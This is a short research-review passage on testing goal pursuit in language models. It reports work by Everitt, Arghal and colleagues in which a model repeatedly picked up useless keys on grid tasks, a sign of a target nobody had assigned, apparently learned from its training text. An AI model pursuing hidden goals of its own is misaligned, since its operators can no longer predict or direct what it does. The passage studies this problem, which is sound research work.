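Because Everitt and Arghal and their colleagues chose the goals beforehand, a high score is evidence that a model can pursue an assigned goal. It does not show what the model would pursue without instructions, or whether it has competing goals. Everitt and colleagues mention that training models to finish quickly might explain why they took so few measurements.

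Arghal and colleagues found one sign that the model had a target they had not assigned. When they put a key on a grid with no door to unlock, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The idea that the model likes keys also predicts what it will do on other grids, so it is more than a target made up to excuse these mistakes. On grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in a game.
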